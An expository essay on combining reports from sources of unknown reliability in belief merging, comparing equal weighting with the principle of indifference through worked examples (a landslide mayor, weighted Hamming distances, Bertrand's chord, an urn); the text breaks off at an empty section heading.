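# Equal weights and the principle of indifference when the reliability of sources is unknown

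## What it means to combine reports from sources of unknown reliability

People often have to form a single view from conflicting reports. For example, two experts might examine the same hillside and disagree about whether the ground at its foot is stable. Anyone acting on their advice must decide how much weight to give each report. If one expert has a better record on landslides, that expert's report should presumably count for more. Often, though, nobody has any idea how the two experts compare, and then people usually give their reports equal weight.

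Giving equal weight to sources of unknown reliability resembles the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Researchers disagree about whether equal weighting is sound, and the answer may depend on what the reports are about and what the combined result is for.

A source is anything that supplies a report, such as a witness, an expert, a sensor, a database or a forecast. Its reliability is how likely its reports are to be true or close to the truth. Its weight is a number that determines how much its report counts in the combined result, so counting sources equally means giving them all the same weight.

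Paolo Liberatore's *Belief Integration and Source Reliability Assessment* (2018) describes an invented case in which a lot depends on how the sources are weighted. The mayor of a mountain town must quickly decide how to protect some houses from a landslide, and he asks three experts. Akai reports that the subsoil at the toe of the landslide is stable. Bialetti reports that it is not stable, but that the mass of earth is not large. Connors reports that the subsoil is stable and the mass is not large. The mayor and his supporters know nothing about landslides, so he tosses coins to decide which experts to treat as reliable. Akai and Bialetti win the tosses, the mayor builds a retaining wall, and a week later the landslide buries twelve houses.

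From November 2005 to September 2006, Wikipedia carried a hoax article about Porchesia, supposedly a Mediterranean island with 300,000 inhabitants. Wikipedia's article on the Mediterranean Sea never mentioned the island, but nobody had assessed the reliability of the users who wrote that article either. As Liberatore points out, the conflict was between sources of unknown reliability.

### Equal, unequal and unknown reliability

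Someone combining reports may know that the sources are equally reliable, know that some are more reliable than others, or not know how they compare. In *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, Liberatore (2022) uses three pairs of sources to distinguish these situations.

The statement that sources are equally reliable is a positive claim about them and needs some evidence. Two temperature sensors of the same kind, in the same condition and next to each other, are equally likely to give a reading close to the actual temperature. Two databases may cover the same domain and be equally likely to be correct. For two experts the claim is much stronger, since they would need the same knowledge, experience and ability.

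A sensor's reliability depends on its make, age and position. Someone who knows that the older of two sensors gives worse readings can give it less weight.

The reliability of sources is unknown when, for example, sensors differ in kind or condition and nobody knows which works better in the current situation. It is also unknown when two experts differ in knowledge and ability but nobody knows by how much or in whose favour, or when two databases cover different domains, so that a piece of information may have been crucial to one and a detail in the other. In the preprint *Merging with unknown reliability* (2021), Liberatore explains that when the reliability of two sources is unknown, either may be more reliable or they may be equally reliable. The published article uses "absent" instead of "unknown", and uses it strictly, so that even knowing only that no source is far better than the rest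 counts as having some information about reliability.

Liberatore holds that sources are sometimes equally reliable, "but not especially often". He bases this on examples, without counting actual cases, and allows that equality is not unlikely for sensors and databases. His claim is most persuasive for human experts, who rarely have the same training and career.

Giving each source a single weight is also a simplification, because a source may know some topics well and others badly. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Who's the Expert?*, consider such sources when the person receiving the reports does not know which topics are which. In their formal language, that person can hold beliefs about each source's expertise as well as about the world. Liberatore handles the same difficulty by splitting one physical source in two. An adviser who knows the press well and retaining walls badly becomes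 a professional source on the press and an amateur source on retaining walls.

*Belief revision by examples*, a 2014 article, observes that the first time anyone merges a set of reports, information about the sources' relative reliability has to come from outside the merging. Liberatore found a partial way around this, which is to assume a ranking of the sources, merge the reports accordingly, and compare the result with what each source reported. The mayor ranked Akai and Bialetti above Connors. One consistent way of merging the reports under that ranking yields a stable subsoil and a small mass, which agrees with everything Connors reported and contradicts Bialetti. This result undermines the ranking that produced it, so the mayor could have rejected that ranking. However, the test can only rule rankings out, and several may remain.

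### Reports, models and distances

Belief merging, a field on the border of logic and computer science, studies how to combine conflicting statements about the world into one consistent set. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) starts with a small example. One source reports *a*, and also that if *b* is true then *c* is true. Another reports *a* and *b*. A third reports that *a* is false. No source disputes *b* or the link from *b* to *c*, so the merged result can contain both. Together they imply *c*, which no single source could have derived. Two of the three sources support *a*, and one may take that as sufficient reason to accept it, but only if the third source has less weight than the other two combined.

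To make this exact, the theory represents each report as a formula, a statement built from simple facts with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". A model of a formula is a complete description of a possible state of the world in which the formula is true. With two facts, a and b, there are four complete descriptions: both are true, only a is true, only b is true, or neither is. The formula "a and b" has one model, while "a" has two because b can be either true or false. Integrity constraints are statements known for certain, and merging is limited to the complete descriptions in which they are true.

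The next ingredient is a distance d(I, J) between two models I and J. Two distances are in common use:

- The Hamming distance is the number of facts on which the two models differ. If a and c are true and b false in one model, and all three are false in another, the distance is 2.
- The drastic distance is 0 if the models are identical and 1 otherwise, however many facts they differ on.

The distance d(I, F) from a model I to a report F is the distance from I to the nearest model of F. It is 0 when F is true in I. Suppose now that m sources supply the reports F₁, …, Fₘ and have the weights w₁, …, wₘ, all of them positive whole numbers. The weighted distance of a model I from the reports is

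Σᵢ wᵢ × d(I, Fᵢ) = w₁ × d(I, F₁) + … + wₘ × d(I, Fₘ).

Merging computes this number for every model that satisfies the integrity constraints and keeps those with the smallest value. If several tie, all of them stay, and the merged result contains only what they have in common.

Only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles every total and doesn't change the order of the models. If Source 1 has weight 2 and Source 2 has weight 1, departing from Source 1 on one fact adds as much to a model's total as departing from Source 2 on two facts.

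### A worked example

Suppose that Source 1 reports that a and b are both true, Source 2 reports that neither is, and there are no integrity constraints. The Hamming distances and the totals are these:

| Model | Distance from Source 1 | Distance from Source 2 | Total with weights 1, 1 | Total with weights 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| b only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
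| neither | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With equal weights, all four models tie at 2, as Liberatore notes of a similar pair of reports, so merging yields no information. With weights 2 and 1, only "a and b" remains, which is exactly what Source 1 reported.

Any difference between the weights produces this change, even when the ratio is far below two to one. For weights w₁ and w₂, the totals in the table are 2w₂, w₁ + w₂ (twice) and 2w₁, so they all tie only when w₁ = w₂. Weights of 101 and 100, for example, give 200, 201, 201 and 202, and the better source alone determines the decision.

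The result also depends on the choice of distance. Under the drastic distance, a model that gets half of a report right is as far from it as one that gets all of it wrong. The totals with equal weights become 1, 2, 2 and 1, so the two compromise models are no longer selected. Integrity constraints can matter more than either the weights or the distance. If we knew that exactly one of a and b is true, only the compromise models would remain. Each has a Hamming distance of 1 from both reports, so no choice of weights could separate them.

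In the mayor's case, equal weights favour the stable subsoil, which in the story means that a wall would hold. The Hamming distances from Akai, Bialetti and Connors add up to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for a stable subsoil and a small mass, the lowest total of the four models. An unstable subsoil and a small mass come to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and the two models with a large mass come to 3 and 4. If Bialetti's weight is raised to 2, the two leading models tie at 2. If it is raised to 3, the unstable subsoil wins with a total of 2 against 3. The mayor has no information about which of these weights is right.

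### How equal weights became the default

Belief merging grew out of belief revision, the theory of how to change a body of beliefs when new information contradicts it. Revision gives precedence to the new information. Peter Revesz, in *Arbitration Solutions to Bargaining and Game Theory Problems* (2014), recalls that this disappointed him because information often comes from sources of "equivalent reliability". He devised an alternative, arbitration, which treats old and new information symmetrically.

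In *On the Semantics of Theory Change* (1993), Revesz gives the example of a jury hearing witnesses of a brawl. Nine witnesses claim that one man started the fight, and two claim that another man did. Revesz stipulates that all the witnesses in this kind of case are equally important, rather than inferring it from the jury's ignorance about them.

The same paper introduced weights with an example about a database course. The instructor can teach the query language Datalog alone or with another language, SQL. Ten students want SQL only, twenty want Datalog only, and five want both plus a third language. Multiplying each group's Hamming distance by its number of students gives a total of 30 for Datalog alone and 35 for the two languages, so the instructor should teach Datalog alone. The weights here are numbers of people, not measures of reliability, and the students express wishes, whereas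 the witnesses express beliefs.

Liberatore credits Revesz's work in the 1990s with the first use of weighted distance to merge reports from sources of different reliability, and names Jinxin Lin as the next to investigate it. Later work dropped the weights. Lin and Mendelzon, who wanted to integrate conflicting databases, settled conflicts by majority rule. The plain sum of distances, which is the weighted sum with every weight set to 1, became a standard tool.

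Equal treatment of sources then became part of the axioms for merging. *Logic Based Merging* (2011), a survey by Konieczny and Pino Pérez, lists conditions that any reasonable merging method should meet. One of these, a fairness condition, requires that when two reports each satisfy the integrity constraints, the merged result be compatible with both or with neither. In the worked example, weights of 1 and 1 meet this condition, but weights of 2 and 1 break it because the result, "a and b", is compatible only with Source 1. A method that gives more weight to a source known to be more reliable can therefore fail a condition for reasonable merging. The survey describes merging as a task for "several sources of equal reliability". A footnote adds that sources may differ in general, but that the survey covers only the equal case, about which there is already a lot to say.

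That is an explicit restriction of scope. The move from unknown reliability to equal reliability is easier to see in Konieczny's *Propositional Belief Merging and Belief Negotiation Model* (2004). He writes that if one knows which sources are less reliable, it is sensible to make them give way first, "but often we do not have such information". He then turns to equally reliable sources because, he argues, merging them is the more fundamental problem and would remain even if we had the information. This is a good reason to study the equal case, but it does not show that the results apply to people who don't know how reliable their sources are.

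Later work has reintroduced weights. *Weighted Merging of Propositional Belief Bases* (Everaere, Fellah and colleagues, 2023) regards equal weights as a stage the field needed to understand its basic framework, and limits the fairness condition to sources with the same weight. A weight stands for reliability when one merges beliefs, and for importance or power when one merges the goals of people who must decide together. In both cases, the weights are given. Someone who merges beliefs without knowing the weights can still run the calculation by setting each one to 1, and will get the same result as someone who knows that the sources are equally reliable. This leaves open whether one may treat unknown reliability as equal reliability.

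## The principle of indifference and its paradoxes

The principle of indifference seems to justify giving equal weights to sources of unknown reliability, since we have no more reason to trust one than another. The principle is much older than belief merging, and most of the debate about it concerns coins, cubes and circles. In these simple cases, the principle can give several incompatible answers for the same state of ignorance.

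### An exact statement

The principle of indifference, as Novack states it in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference*, is that if you have no more reason to believe A than B, or B than A, your beliefs ought not to lean towards either. Novack writes A ≈ B when the reasons are symmetric in this way and A ~ B when the beliefs are. In this notation, the principle is that if A ≈ B, one ought to have A ~ B.

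Someone can favour neither A nor B by giving both the same degree of belief, disbelieving both, or suspending judgement on both. The more familiar version of the principle of indifference, which gives each of n rival possibilities a probability of 1/n, also assumes that beliefs come in degrees that obey the rules of probability.

Reasons can be symmetric because there are none, or because there are many and they balance. Someone who knows nothing about a coin has no reason to expect heads rather than tails. Someone who has tossed it ten thousand times and counted about five thousand heads has a lot of evidence, but it doesn't favour either side. Novack's conditional covers both people. Williamson (2018), in *Justifying the principle of indifference*, distinguishes three versions, from the weakest to the strongest:

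- If there is no evidence at all, give every basic possibility the same probability.
- If the evidence stays the same when the possibilities swap places, give them all the same probability.
- If equal probabilities are compatible with the evidence, adopt them.

Suppose an experiment has three possible outcomes. If we know only that none of them has a chance above 1/2, we have the same evidence about each, and the middle version of the principle gives each a probability of 1/3. If we instead know only that the chance of one particular outcome is between 0.3 and 0.9, our evidence about that outcome differs from our evidence about the other two. The strongest version still gives each outcome 1/3, because 1/3 is within the range, even though most of the range lies above it.

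### From Laplace to Keynes

Leibniz stated the principle in a memorandum of 1678, as van Fraassen (1989) recounts in *Indifference*. In the 1730s, Daniel Bernoulli used it to argue that the arrangement of the planets was not due to chance. The six planets then known all orbit within 7.5 degrees of the plane of the sun's equator. The largest possible inclination is 90 degrees, so Bernoulli gave each planet a probability of 7.5/90, or 1/12, of orbiting so close to that plane by chance. The probability for all six is (1/12)⁶, about 3 in 10 million.

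Pierre-Simon Laplace made the principle the basis of probability theory. He defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases, and called cases equally possible when we are equally undecided about them.

The principle's best-known success is a problem posed by the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon. If someone drops a needle on a floor with parallel lines two needle lengths apart, how likely is it to cross a line? Buffon assumed that all distances from the nearest line are equally likely, that all angles are too, and that distance and angle are independent. The answer is then 1/π, or about 0.318, and van Fraassen reports that experiments agree with it very well. But he also shows that the answer is 1/4 if one describes the needle by how far it reaches towards the line, instead of by its angle, and assumes that all values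 of that quantity are equally likely.

Johannes von Kries called the rule the principle of insufficient reason, and John Maynard Keynes gave it its present name in 1921. Keynes thought it needed a restriction, and Novack adapts one of his examples. A murder suspect has fled to northwestern Europe, and we know nothing else about where he is. We have no more reason to think he is in France than in England, in Scotland, or in Great Britain. If all four places have the same probability p, Great Britain's probability must also be at least 2p, since it contains both England and Scotland. That is possible only if p is zero.

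Keynes proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that do not split into further alternatives of the same form. Great Britain splits into England, Scotland and Wales, so it does not qualify. The restriction works well for the faces of a die, but less well for the suspect, because France splits into regions and regions into towns, and it is unclear where the splitting should stop.

The restriction also has a drawback, as an example from von Kries shows. Two cards from different packs lie face down, and the one we turn over is black. If we give equal probability to the four combinations of colours, the probability that the other card is also black is 1/2. If we instead give equal probability to there being no black cards, one or two, it is 2/3. Keynes preferred the combinations, because "one black card" splits into two of them. But then learning the colour of one card gives us no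 information about the colour of the other. If we treated an urn of black and white balls the same way, drawing a hundred black balls in a row would give us no reason to expect another.

### The cube factory and the wine and water

The principle is harder to apply to quantities such as length, because any range of lengths can be divided into shorter ranges. In van Fraassen's example, a factory makes iron cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and we know nothing else about them. How likely is the next cube to have a side of at most 1 cm? We could spread our belief evenly over the possible side lengths, face areas or volumes.

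| Quantity | Possible values | Values if the side is at most 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side length | up to 2 cm | up to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | up to 4 cm² | up to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | up to 8 cm³ | up to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

All three rows describe the same cubes. A uniform distribution over one quantity is non-uniform over the other two, so nobody can be indifferent about all three. Philosophers call this the partition problem, because the probabilities depend on how one divides the possibilities.

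A puzzle by Richard von Mises is harder to answer by claiming that one quantity is more basic than another, as one might claim that length is more basic than area or volume. In van Fraassen's version, a glass contains 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. How likely is it that at least 5 cc is water?

- The amount of water is between 1 and 9 cc. If all amounts are equally likely, the probability is 4/8, or 1/2.
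- The ratio of wine to water is between 1/9 and 9, and it must be at most 1. If all ratios are equally likely, the probability is (1 − 1/9)/(9 − 1/9), or 1/10.
- The ratio of water to wine is also between 1/9 and 9, but it must be at least 1. If all of these ratios are equally likely, the probability is (9 − 1)/(9 − 1/9), or 9/10.

The two ratios have the same range and differ only in which liquid comes first, yet they give 1/10 and 9/10.

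Many writers have concluded that such problems are not well posed, and that we must first learn which quantity has a uniform distribution. Van Fraassen replies that this amounts to giving up the principle, whose purpose was to supply probabilities when we lack that information. I find it hard to answer this objection for the cube factory, where the story gives no other information.

### Bertrand's chord

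The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version in the nineteenth century. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are three well-known answers:

- **1/2.** A chord is longer than the side if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. If all distances from the centre are equally likely, this happens half of the time.
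- **1/3.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle. The chord is longer than the side if its other end lies on the opposite third of the circle.
- **1/4.** The midpoint of a long chord lies inside a circle with half the radius. That smaller circle has a quarter of the area.

Bertrand wanted to exclude problems with infinitely many alternatives. But the paradox remains when the number of chords is finite, as Churchill and Williams (2026) show in *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*. They construct finite sets of evenly spaced chords and give each chord in a set the same probability. In one set, the chords join points spaced evenly around the circle, and the proportion of long chords approaches 1/3 as the number of points grows. In another, the midpoints are evenly spaced along radii, and the proportion approaches 1/2. Their construction for 1/4 mistakenly puts the midpoints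 on circles whose radii increase in equal steps, which gives 1/2 again. It gives 1/4 if the rings between the circles have equal areas instead.

Sassoli de Bianchi (2026), in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, argues that each answer is correct for a different physical process. A stick thrown onto the circle gives 1/2, two pebbles thrown onto the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble thrown inside the circle to mark the midpoint gives 1/4. We may still not know how the person throws the stick, and some ways of throwing it favour some positions over others. Sassoli de Bianchi therefore averages over all the ways of throwing it, and proves that every such average gives 1/2 if it treats equal lengths alike.

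This result depends on knowing which lengths count as equal, and he also proves that ignorance alone cannot determine this. Suppose a quantity lies between 0 and 2, and we want probabilities that stay the same however we rearrange the range. If they stay the same when pieces of equal length swap places, the distribution must be uniform, so the lower half has a probability of 1/2. If we then squeeze the lower half into the lowest quarter and stretch the upper half to fill the rest, the lowest quarter has a probability of 1/2. A uniform distribution gives it 1/4, so no distribution stays the same under both operations.

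Someone who applies the principle to a continuous quantity therefore needs a measure of size from somewhere else, such as the physics of the stick. The symmetry of the circle is not enough, since rotating the circle changes none of the three answers. According to *The Principles of Probability* (2025), measure theory, the standard mathematics of probability, contains no rigorous version of the principle and so provides no way to separate its valid uses from its invalid ones. That work formulates the principle within inductive logic instead.

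### Penny z and the weight of evidence

Even when everybody agrees on how to divide the possibilities, a probability of 1/2 can be based on different amounts of knowledge. Karl Popper gave the example of a coin, "penny z", that nobody has ever tossed. By the principle of indifference, the probability that some future toss will land heads is 1/2. If we then toss the coin a million times and almost exactly half of the tosses land heads, we have learned a great deal about the coin, but the probability for the future toss is still 1/2. Popper saw this as a paradox for anyone who thinks of probability as a rational degree of belief.

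Keynes had already distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the argument for it, by which he meant roughly the amount of relevant evidence. New evidence can raise or lower the probability or leave it unchanged, but it always increases the weight.

The usual reply to Popper is that the extra evidence makes the probability less sensitive to later evidence. We can model this by describing a person's beliefs about the coin's bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. The probability of heads on the next toss is a/(a + b). Each observed head adds 1 to a, and each observed tail adds 1 to b.

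Beta(1, 1) spreads belief evenly over all possible biases, so it suits someone who knows nothing about the coin. Beta(100, 100) is what that person would have after seeing 99 heads and 99 tails. Both give heads a probability of 1/2. If the next five tosses all land heads, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(6, 1), and the probability of heads rises to 6/7, or about 0.86. Beta(100, 100) becomes Beta(105, 100), and the probability rises only to 105/205, or about 0.51.

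This explains what the person has learned, but the difference is in their beliefs about the bias, not in the probability they give to a single toss. Someone who must bet once on the next toss, with no chance to observe more, would treat the tested and untested coins alike. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that people who adopt an indifference principle normally confuse risk with uncertainty. In cases of risk, the chances are known, as they nearly are for the tested coin. Some philosophers instead represent ignorance by a set of probability functions, known as an imprecise probability.

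The partition problem recurs here, because Beta(1, 1) is uniform over the coin's bias but not over other quantities that describe the same coin. Another common prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), is uniform over a transformation of the bias. Both priors initially give heads a probability of 1/2, but after five heads in a row, Beta(1/2, 1/2) gives 5.5/6, or about 0.92, while Beta(1, 1) gives about 0.86.

### Jaynes on symmetry and entropy

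The physicist E. T. Jaynes tried to save the principle by applying it to problems instead of possibilities. He looked for changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one, and required the probabilities to stay the same under them. For example, Bertrand did not specify the circle's size or position, so the answer shouldn't depend on them. Jaynes showed that only 1/2 meets this requirement, which is also Sassoli de Bianchi's answer for the stick.

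The method also explains why Buffon was right to use the angle of the needle. The orientation of the floor should make no difference. If we turn the floor, equal ranges of angles remain equal, but equal ranges of the needle's reach towards the line do not, so the uniform distribution should be over the angle.

For a quantity that cannot be negative, such as length, often only the unit of measurement is arbitrary. Van Fraassen explains that the probability of a range must then be proportional to the difference between the logarithms of its ends, so the range from 1 to 10 is as likely as the range from 10 to 100. This removes the contradiction in the cube factory, provided that we exclude zero, whose logarithm is infinite. If the side is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is at most 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or about 0.63. The equivalent probability for area, that a face is at most 4 cm²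 given that it is between 1 and 9 cm², is log 4/log 9, which is the same number.

However, Peter Milne found that the method fails for the wine and water. If we apply the logarithmic rule to the proportion of water, the probability of at least 5 cc of water is log(0.9/0.5)/log(0.9/0.1), or about 0.27. If we apply it to the ratio of wine to water, the probability is 0.5. Both quantities are positive, and neither depends on the choice of units. According to van Fraassen, Jaynes himself conceded that this problem remains ambiguous, and that merely declaring complete ignorance doesn't determine any probabilities. To use Jaynes's method, we therefore have to know which changes would leave the problem essentially the same.

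Jaynes also proposed a rule for cases in which we have partial information, the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ),

and it is largest when they are all equal. The rule is to choose, from the probabilities compatible with the evidence, those with the highest entropy. If we know only that one of three outcomes has a probability of 1/2, the rule gives 1/4 to each of the others. With no information at all, it gives 1/3 to each, just as the principle of indifference does.

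The main objection is that the result of maximum entropy depends on how we list the possibilities. If a ball may be red, blue or green, maximum entropy gives red a probability of 1/3. If we list only "red" and "not red", it gives red 1/2. For continuous quantities, we also have to say which ranges count as equal, which was the original difficulty.

### White and Novack on evidential symmetry

Another defence is that the paradoxes never satisfy the principle's condition. Roger White argued for this in 2010, and Novack restates his argument for a factory that makes square plates with sides of up to 2 inches. Consider four statements about the next plate:

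- L₁: its side is between 0 and 1 inch.
- L₂: its side is between 1 and 2 inches.
- A₁: its area is between 0 and 1 square inch.
- A₂: its area is between 1 and 2 square inches.

It seems that we have no more reason to believe L₁ than L₂, or A₁ than A₂, or the reverse. But L₁ and A₁ describe exactly the same plates. If evidential symmetry carries over from one pair to the next, as White assumes, then we also have no more reason to believe L₂ than A₂, or the reverse. Yet L₂ is true of every plate with an area between 1 and 4 square inches, so it is true whenever A₂ is and in other cases too, and surely we have more reason to believe it. Because this contradiction arises without the principle of indifference, White concludes that at least one of the two apparent symmetries doesn't exist and that the principle is not refuted.

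Novack objects that if one of the symmetries fails, as White argues, we must have more reason to believe one statement of a pair than the other, although by assumption we know nothing relevant to either. White also doesn't show which symmetry fails, so even if he is right, a visitor to the factory can't use the principle to set probabilities.

It is also doubtful that evidential symmetry is always transitive. Novack borrows an example from Branden Fitelson in which police show a witness to a getaway car a long row of colour samples. Neighbouring samples look the same to him, so he never has more reason to pick one than the next. But he may have much more reason to pick the first than the thousandth. Transitivity could also fail because having no more reason to believe either of two claims than the other may mean that the evidence for them is equally strong or that it cannot be compared.

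Novack's own defence accepts both symmetries in the factory and rejects the rules about belief that lead from them to a contradiction. Under one such rule, if we favour neither of two incompatible statements, we must be less confident in each than in any weaker version of the other. Suppose you have no idea whether Bertrand Russell wore a blue sweater or a red one on his fortieth birthday. The rule requires you to be more confident that he wore a blue top of some kind than that he wore a red sweater. Novack thinks you may suspend judgement on all three claims.

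The drawback, as Novack acknowledges, is that degrees of belief no longer have to obey the rules of probability. This version of the principle can rule out favouring one possibility, but it doesn't supply a number for a calculation. Eva (2019), in *Principles of Indifference*, also finds a consistent version by working with comparisons of confidence. Deriving equal numerical weights from ignorance would require more than either of them offers.

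Novack also connects the principle to a dispute about whether evidence ever leaves a choice of what to believe. If the requirements of rationality are the same for two statements whenever the evidence for them is symmetric, then anyone who rejects the principle must accept that the same evidence sometimes permits a person to lean either way. Liu, in *How to be indifferent* (forthcoming), uses this dispute to defend the principle. Liu argues that the partition problem is one form of a challenge already faced both by people who think that evidence can permit several states of belief and by people who think that it permits only one, and that each side has its own way to answer it. But if both 1/2 and 1/8 are permissible in the cube factory, the principle doesn't determine which of them to act on.

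### Arguments from chance, accuracy and caution

Some philosophers have tried to derive the principle of indifference from rules that people already accept. David Lewis's Principal Principle is roughly that someone who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, should match their confidence in the event to that chance. Hawthorne, Landes and colleagues argue in *The Principal Principle Implies the Principle of Indifference* (2015) that anyone who accepts this rule is committed to a version of indifference. A 2017 reply, *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference*, disputes the derivation.

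Pettigrew's *Accuracy, Risk, and the Principle of Indifference* argues for the principle from the aim of having accurate beliefs. One can measure the inaccuracy of a set of probabilities by adding the squares of their distances from the truth, where a true statement counts as 1 and a false one as 0. If there are two possibilities and you give them 0.8 and 0.2, your inaccuracy is 0.08 if the likelier one is true and 1.28 if it is false. If you give each of them 0.5, your inaccuracy is 0.5 either way. Someone who wants to keep their worst-case inaccuracy as low as possible should therefore choose equal probabilities.

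*Laws of Credence and Laws of Choice* (2017) examines how much Pettigrew's argument depends on Maximin, the rule of judging each option by its worst outcome. Maximin is extremely cautious. Someone willing to risk a large error for the chance of a small one could choose 0.8 and 0.2, and would need some further reason to regard that choice as irrational.

Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that Pettigrew's version of the principle makes it impossible to learn from experience. This is the same problem that arose with the two cards. Suppose that all 32 possible sequences of heads and tails in five coin tosses are equally probable. After four heads, only two sequences remain, one ending in heads and the other in tails, and they are still equally probable, so we have learned nothing about the fifth toss. Pettigrew (2022), in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*,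 responds by weakening the conclusion. On his later view, uniform probabilities are no longer mandatory, but they are rationally permissible even if they prevent such learning.

Williamson also argues from the worst case, but he considers practical losses. His argument applies to someone who doesn't yet know what decisions they will face. He assumes that this person should expect no loss from fully believing a true proposition, and a greater loss the less they believe it. He also assumes they should expect the loss to depend only on how strongly they believe that proposition, and losses on independent matters to add up. These assumptions imply that the loss from believing a true proposition to degree B is −k log B, where k is a positive constant.

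With k = 1 and natural logarithms, someone who believes one of two possibilities to degree 0.8 and the other to degree 0.2 loses 0.22 if the first is true and 1.61 if the second is. Someone who believes both to degree 0.5 loses 0.69 in either case. More generally, Williamson shows that equal probabilities minimise the worst expected loss whenever they are compatible with the evidence. This is the strongest of his three versions of the principle. If the evidence rules out equal probabilities, the best choice is the compatible probabilities with the highest entropy. For a coin whose chance of heads is known to be between 0.6 and 0.9, that means believing in heads to degree 0.6.

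The same mathematics would work with inaccuracy in place of practical loss, but Williamson advises against that reading. According to Evidentialism, beliefs are rational if and only if they are compatible with the evidence. If there is no evidence, a probability of 0.8 is as compatible with it as 0.5 is. Caution can be a reason to choose 0.5, but it isn't evidence that the two possibilities are equally likely.

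Williamson considers only finite lists of possibilities because he knows that the principle leads to inconsistencies in infinite cases. This restriction excludes the cube factory example. It also makes the probabilities depend on the most detailed possibilities a person can express, so two people with the same evidence but different vocabularies may reach different conclusions.

The argument is weaker when the person already knows what is at stake. The mayor in Liberatore's story knew that he had to protect houses from a landslide, and that trusting the wrong expert could bury them. The cautious choice for him depended on how much harm each mistake would do, and he did not have to guess at the losses from decisions he could not foresee.

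## Why unknown reliability is not the same as equal reliability

The mayor knew nothing about how his three experts compared. If he had given their reports equal weight for that reason, he would have treated the experts the way someone applying the principle of indifference treats the faces of a die. According to Liberatore, assuming equal reliability here is the belief-merging version of the principle and is unwarranted for similar reasons. The parallel is close but imperfect, and Liberatore's main example is an objection to a narrower mistake than applying the principle.

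### From possibilities to sources

Each part of the principle has a counterpart in merging:

| Principle of indifference | Equal weighting |
|---|---|
| Possibilities, such as heads and tails | Sources, such as Akai and Bialetti |
| The probability of each possibility | The weight of each source |
| No reason to think one possibility likelier than another | No reason to think one source more reliable than another |
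| Give every possibility the same probability | Give every source the same weight |

The link between the two columns is Liberatore's view that a source's weight expresses how likely its reports are to be true, or at least close to the truth. Weighing a source then means judging the probability of an event, namely that its report is true.

The analogy with a coin toss is exact when two sources contradict each other on a yes-or-no question. Suppose one expert reports only that the subsoil is stable, and another reports only that it is not. Exactly one of them is right, just as a coin lands either heads or tails. The principle of indifference gives each expert a probability of 1/2 of being right, and equal weights produce a tie.

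Several sources can be right at once. Akai reported a stable subsoil, and Connors reported a stable subsoil and a small mass, so both may be right. Sources can also all be wrong, as when one reports that *a* and *b* are both true, another reports that neither is, and in fact only *a* is true. The probabilities that the sources are right therefore need not add up to 1. Indifference between two rival possibilities fixes the probability of each at 1/2, but two equally reliable experts may each be right nine times out of ten, or only one time in ten.

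Weights also behave differently from probabilities, because the ratio between two weights has no upper limit. If a source is right 60% of the time, another source can have twice its weight, but it can't be twice as likely to be right, since that would be 120%. Liberatore describes the connection between weights and probabilities as qualitative. The two rules are alike in assigning equal numbers when there is no reason to favour anything.

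### The urn

Liberatore illustrates the problem with the kind of urn economists use to distinguish known from unknown probabilities. It contains 20 yellow balls and 40 others that are either all blue or all green, but we don't know which.

The probability of drawing a yellow ball is 1/3. We have no reason to think blue more likely than green, so we might give each 1/3 too, as if the urn contained 20 balls of each colour. This does no harm for a single draw. But suppose we draw a ball, put it back and draw again. How likely are the two balls to have the same colour?

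With 20 balls of each colour, there are nine equally likely pairs of colours, and three of them match, so the probability is 1/3. With 40 blue balls, it is the probability of two yellow balls plus the probability of two blue ones:

1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 2/3 = 5/9.

The calculation is the same with 40 green balls, so the correct answer is 5/9 whichever colour the 40 balls are. Liberatore adds that new information would not change this. The probability of a match would still be 5/9 if we learned that the factory normally uses green balls and that the blue version is a rare collector's edition.

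However, a person can be indifferent between blue and green and still get the right answer. Suppose that we give a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that the 40 balls are blue and 1/2 to the hypothesis that they are green. The probability of a match is then 1/2 × 5/9 + 1/2 × 5/9, which is again 5/9. Here are the probabilities for all the results of two draws:

| Result of two draws | Pretending there are 20 of each colour | Indifferent between 40 blue and 40 green |
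|---|---|---|
| Both yellow | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Both blue | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Both green | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| One blue and one green | 2/9 | 0 |
| One yellow and one not | 4/9 | 4/9 |

Both approaches give each colour a probability of 1/3 on the first draw, but they can give different probabilities on the second. If we are indifferent between the two hypotheses and draw a blue ball, we learn that the urn contains no green balls, and the probability of blue on the next draw rises to 2/3. If we pretend that there are 20 balls of each colour, that probability stays at 1/3, so we learn nothing about the second draw from the first, as with von Kries's cards.

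Liberatore mentions in passing that one can also reach 5/9 by treating the second draw as dependent on the first, as the 50–50 prior does. This rescues a form of indifference, though he doesn't say so. The answer of 1/3 comes from treating the contents of the urn as equal, which someone who is indifferent between the two hypotheses need not do.

The question about matching colours is also unusually convenient, because its answer is the same under both hypotheses. The probability of drawing two blue balls, by contrast, is 4/9 if the urn contains blue balls and 0 if it doesn't. The 50–50 prior gives 2/9, and news of the collector's edition would lower that considerably. The answers to questions like this depend on the prior, which is open to all the usual objections to deriving probabilities from ignorance.

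### Ignorance about which source is better

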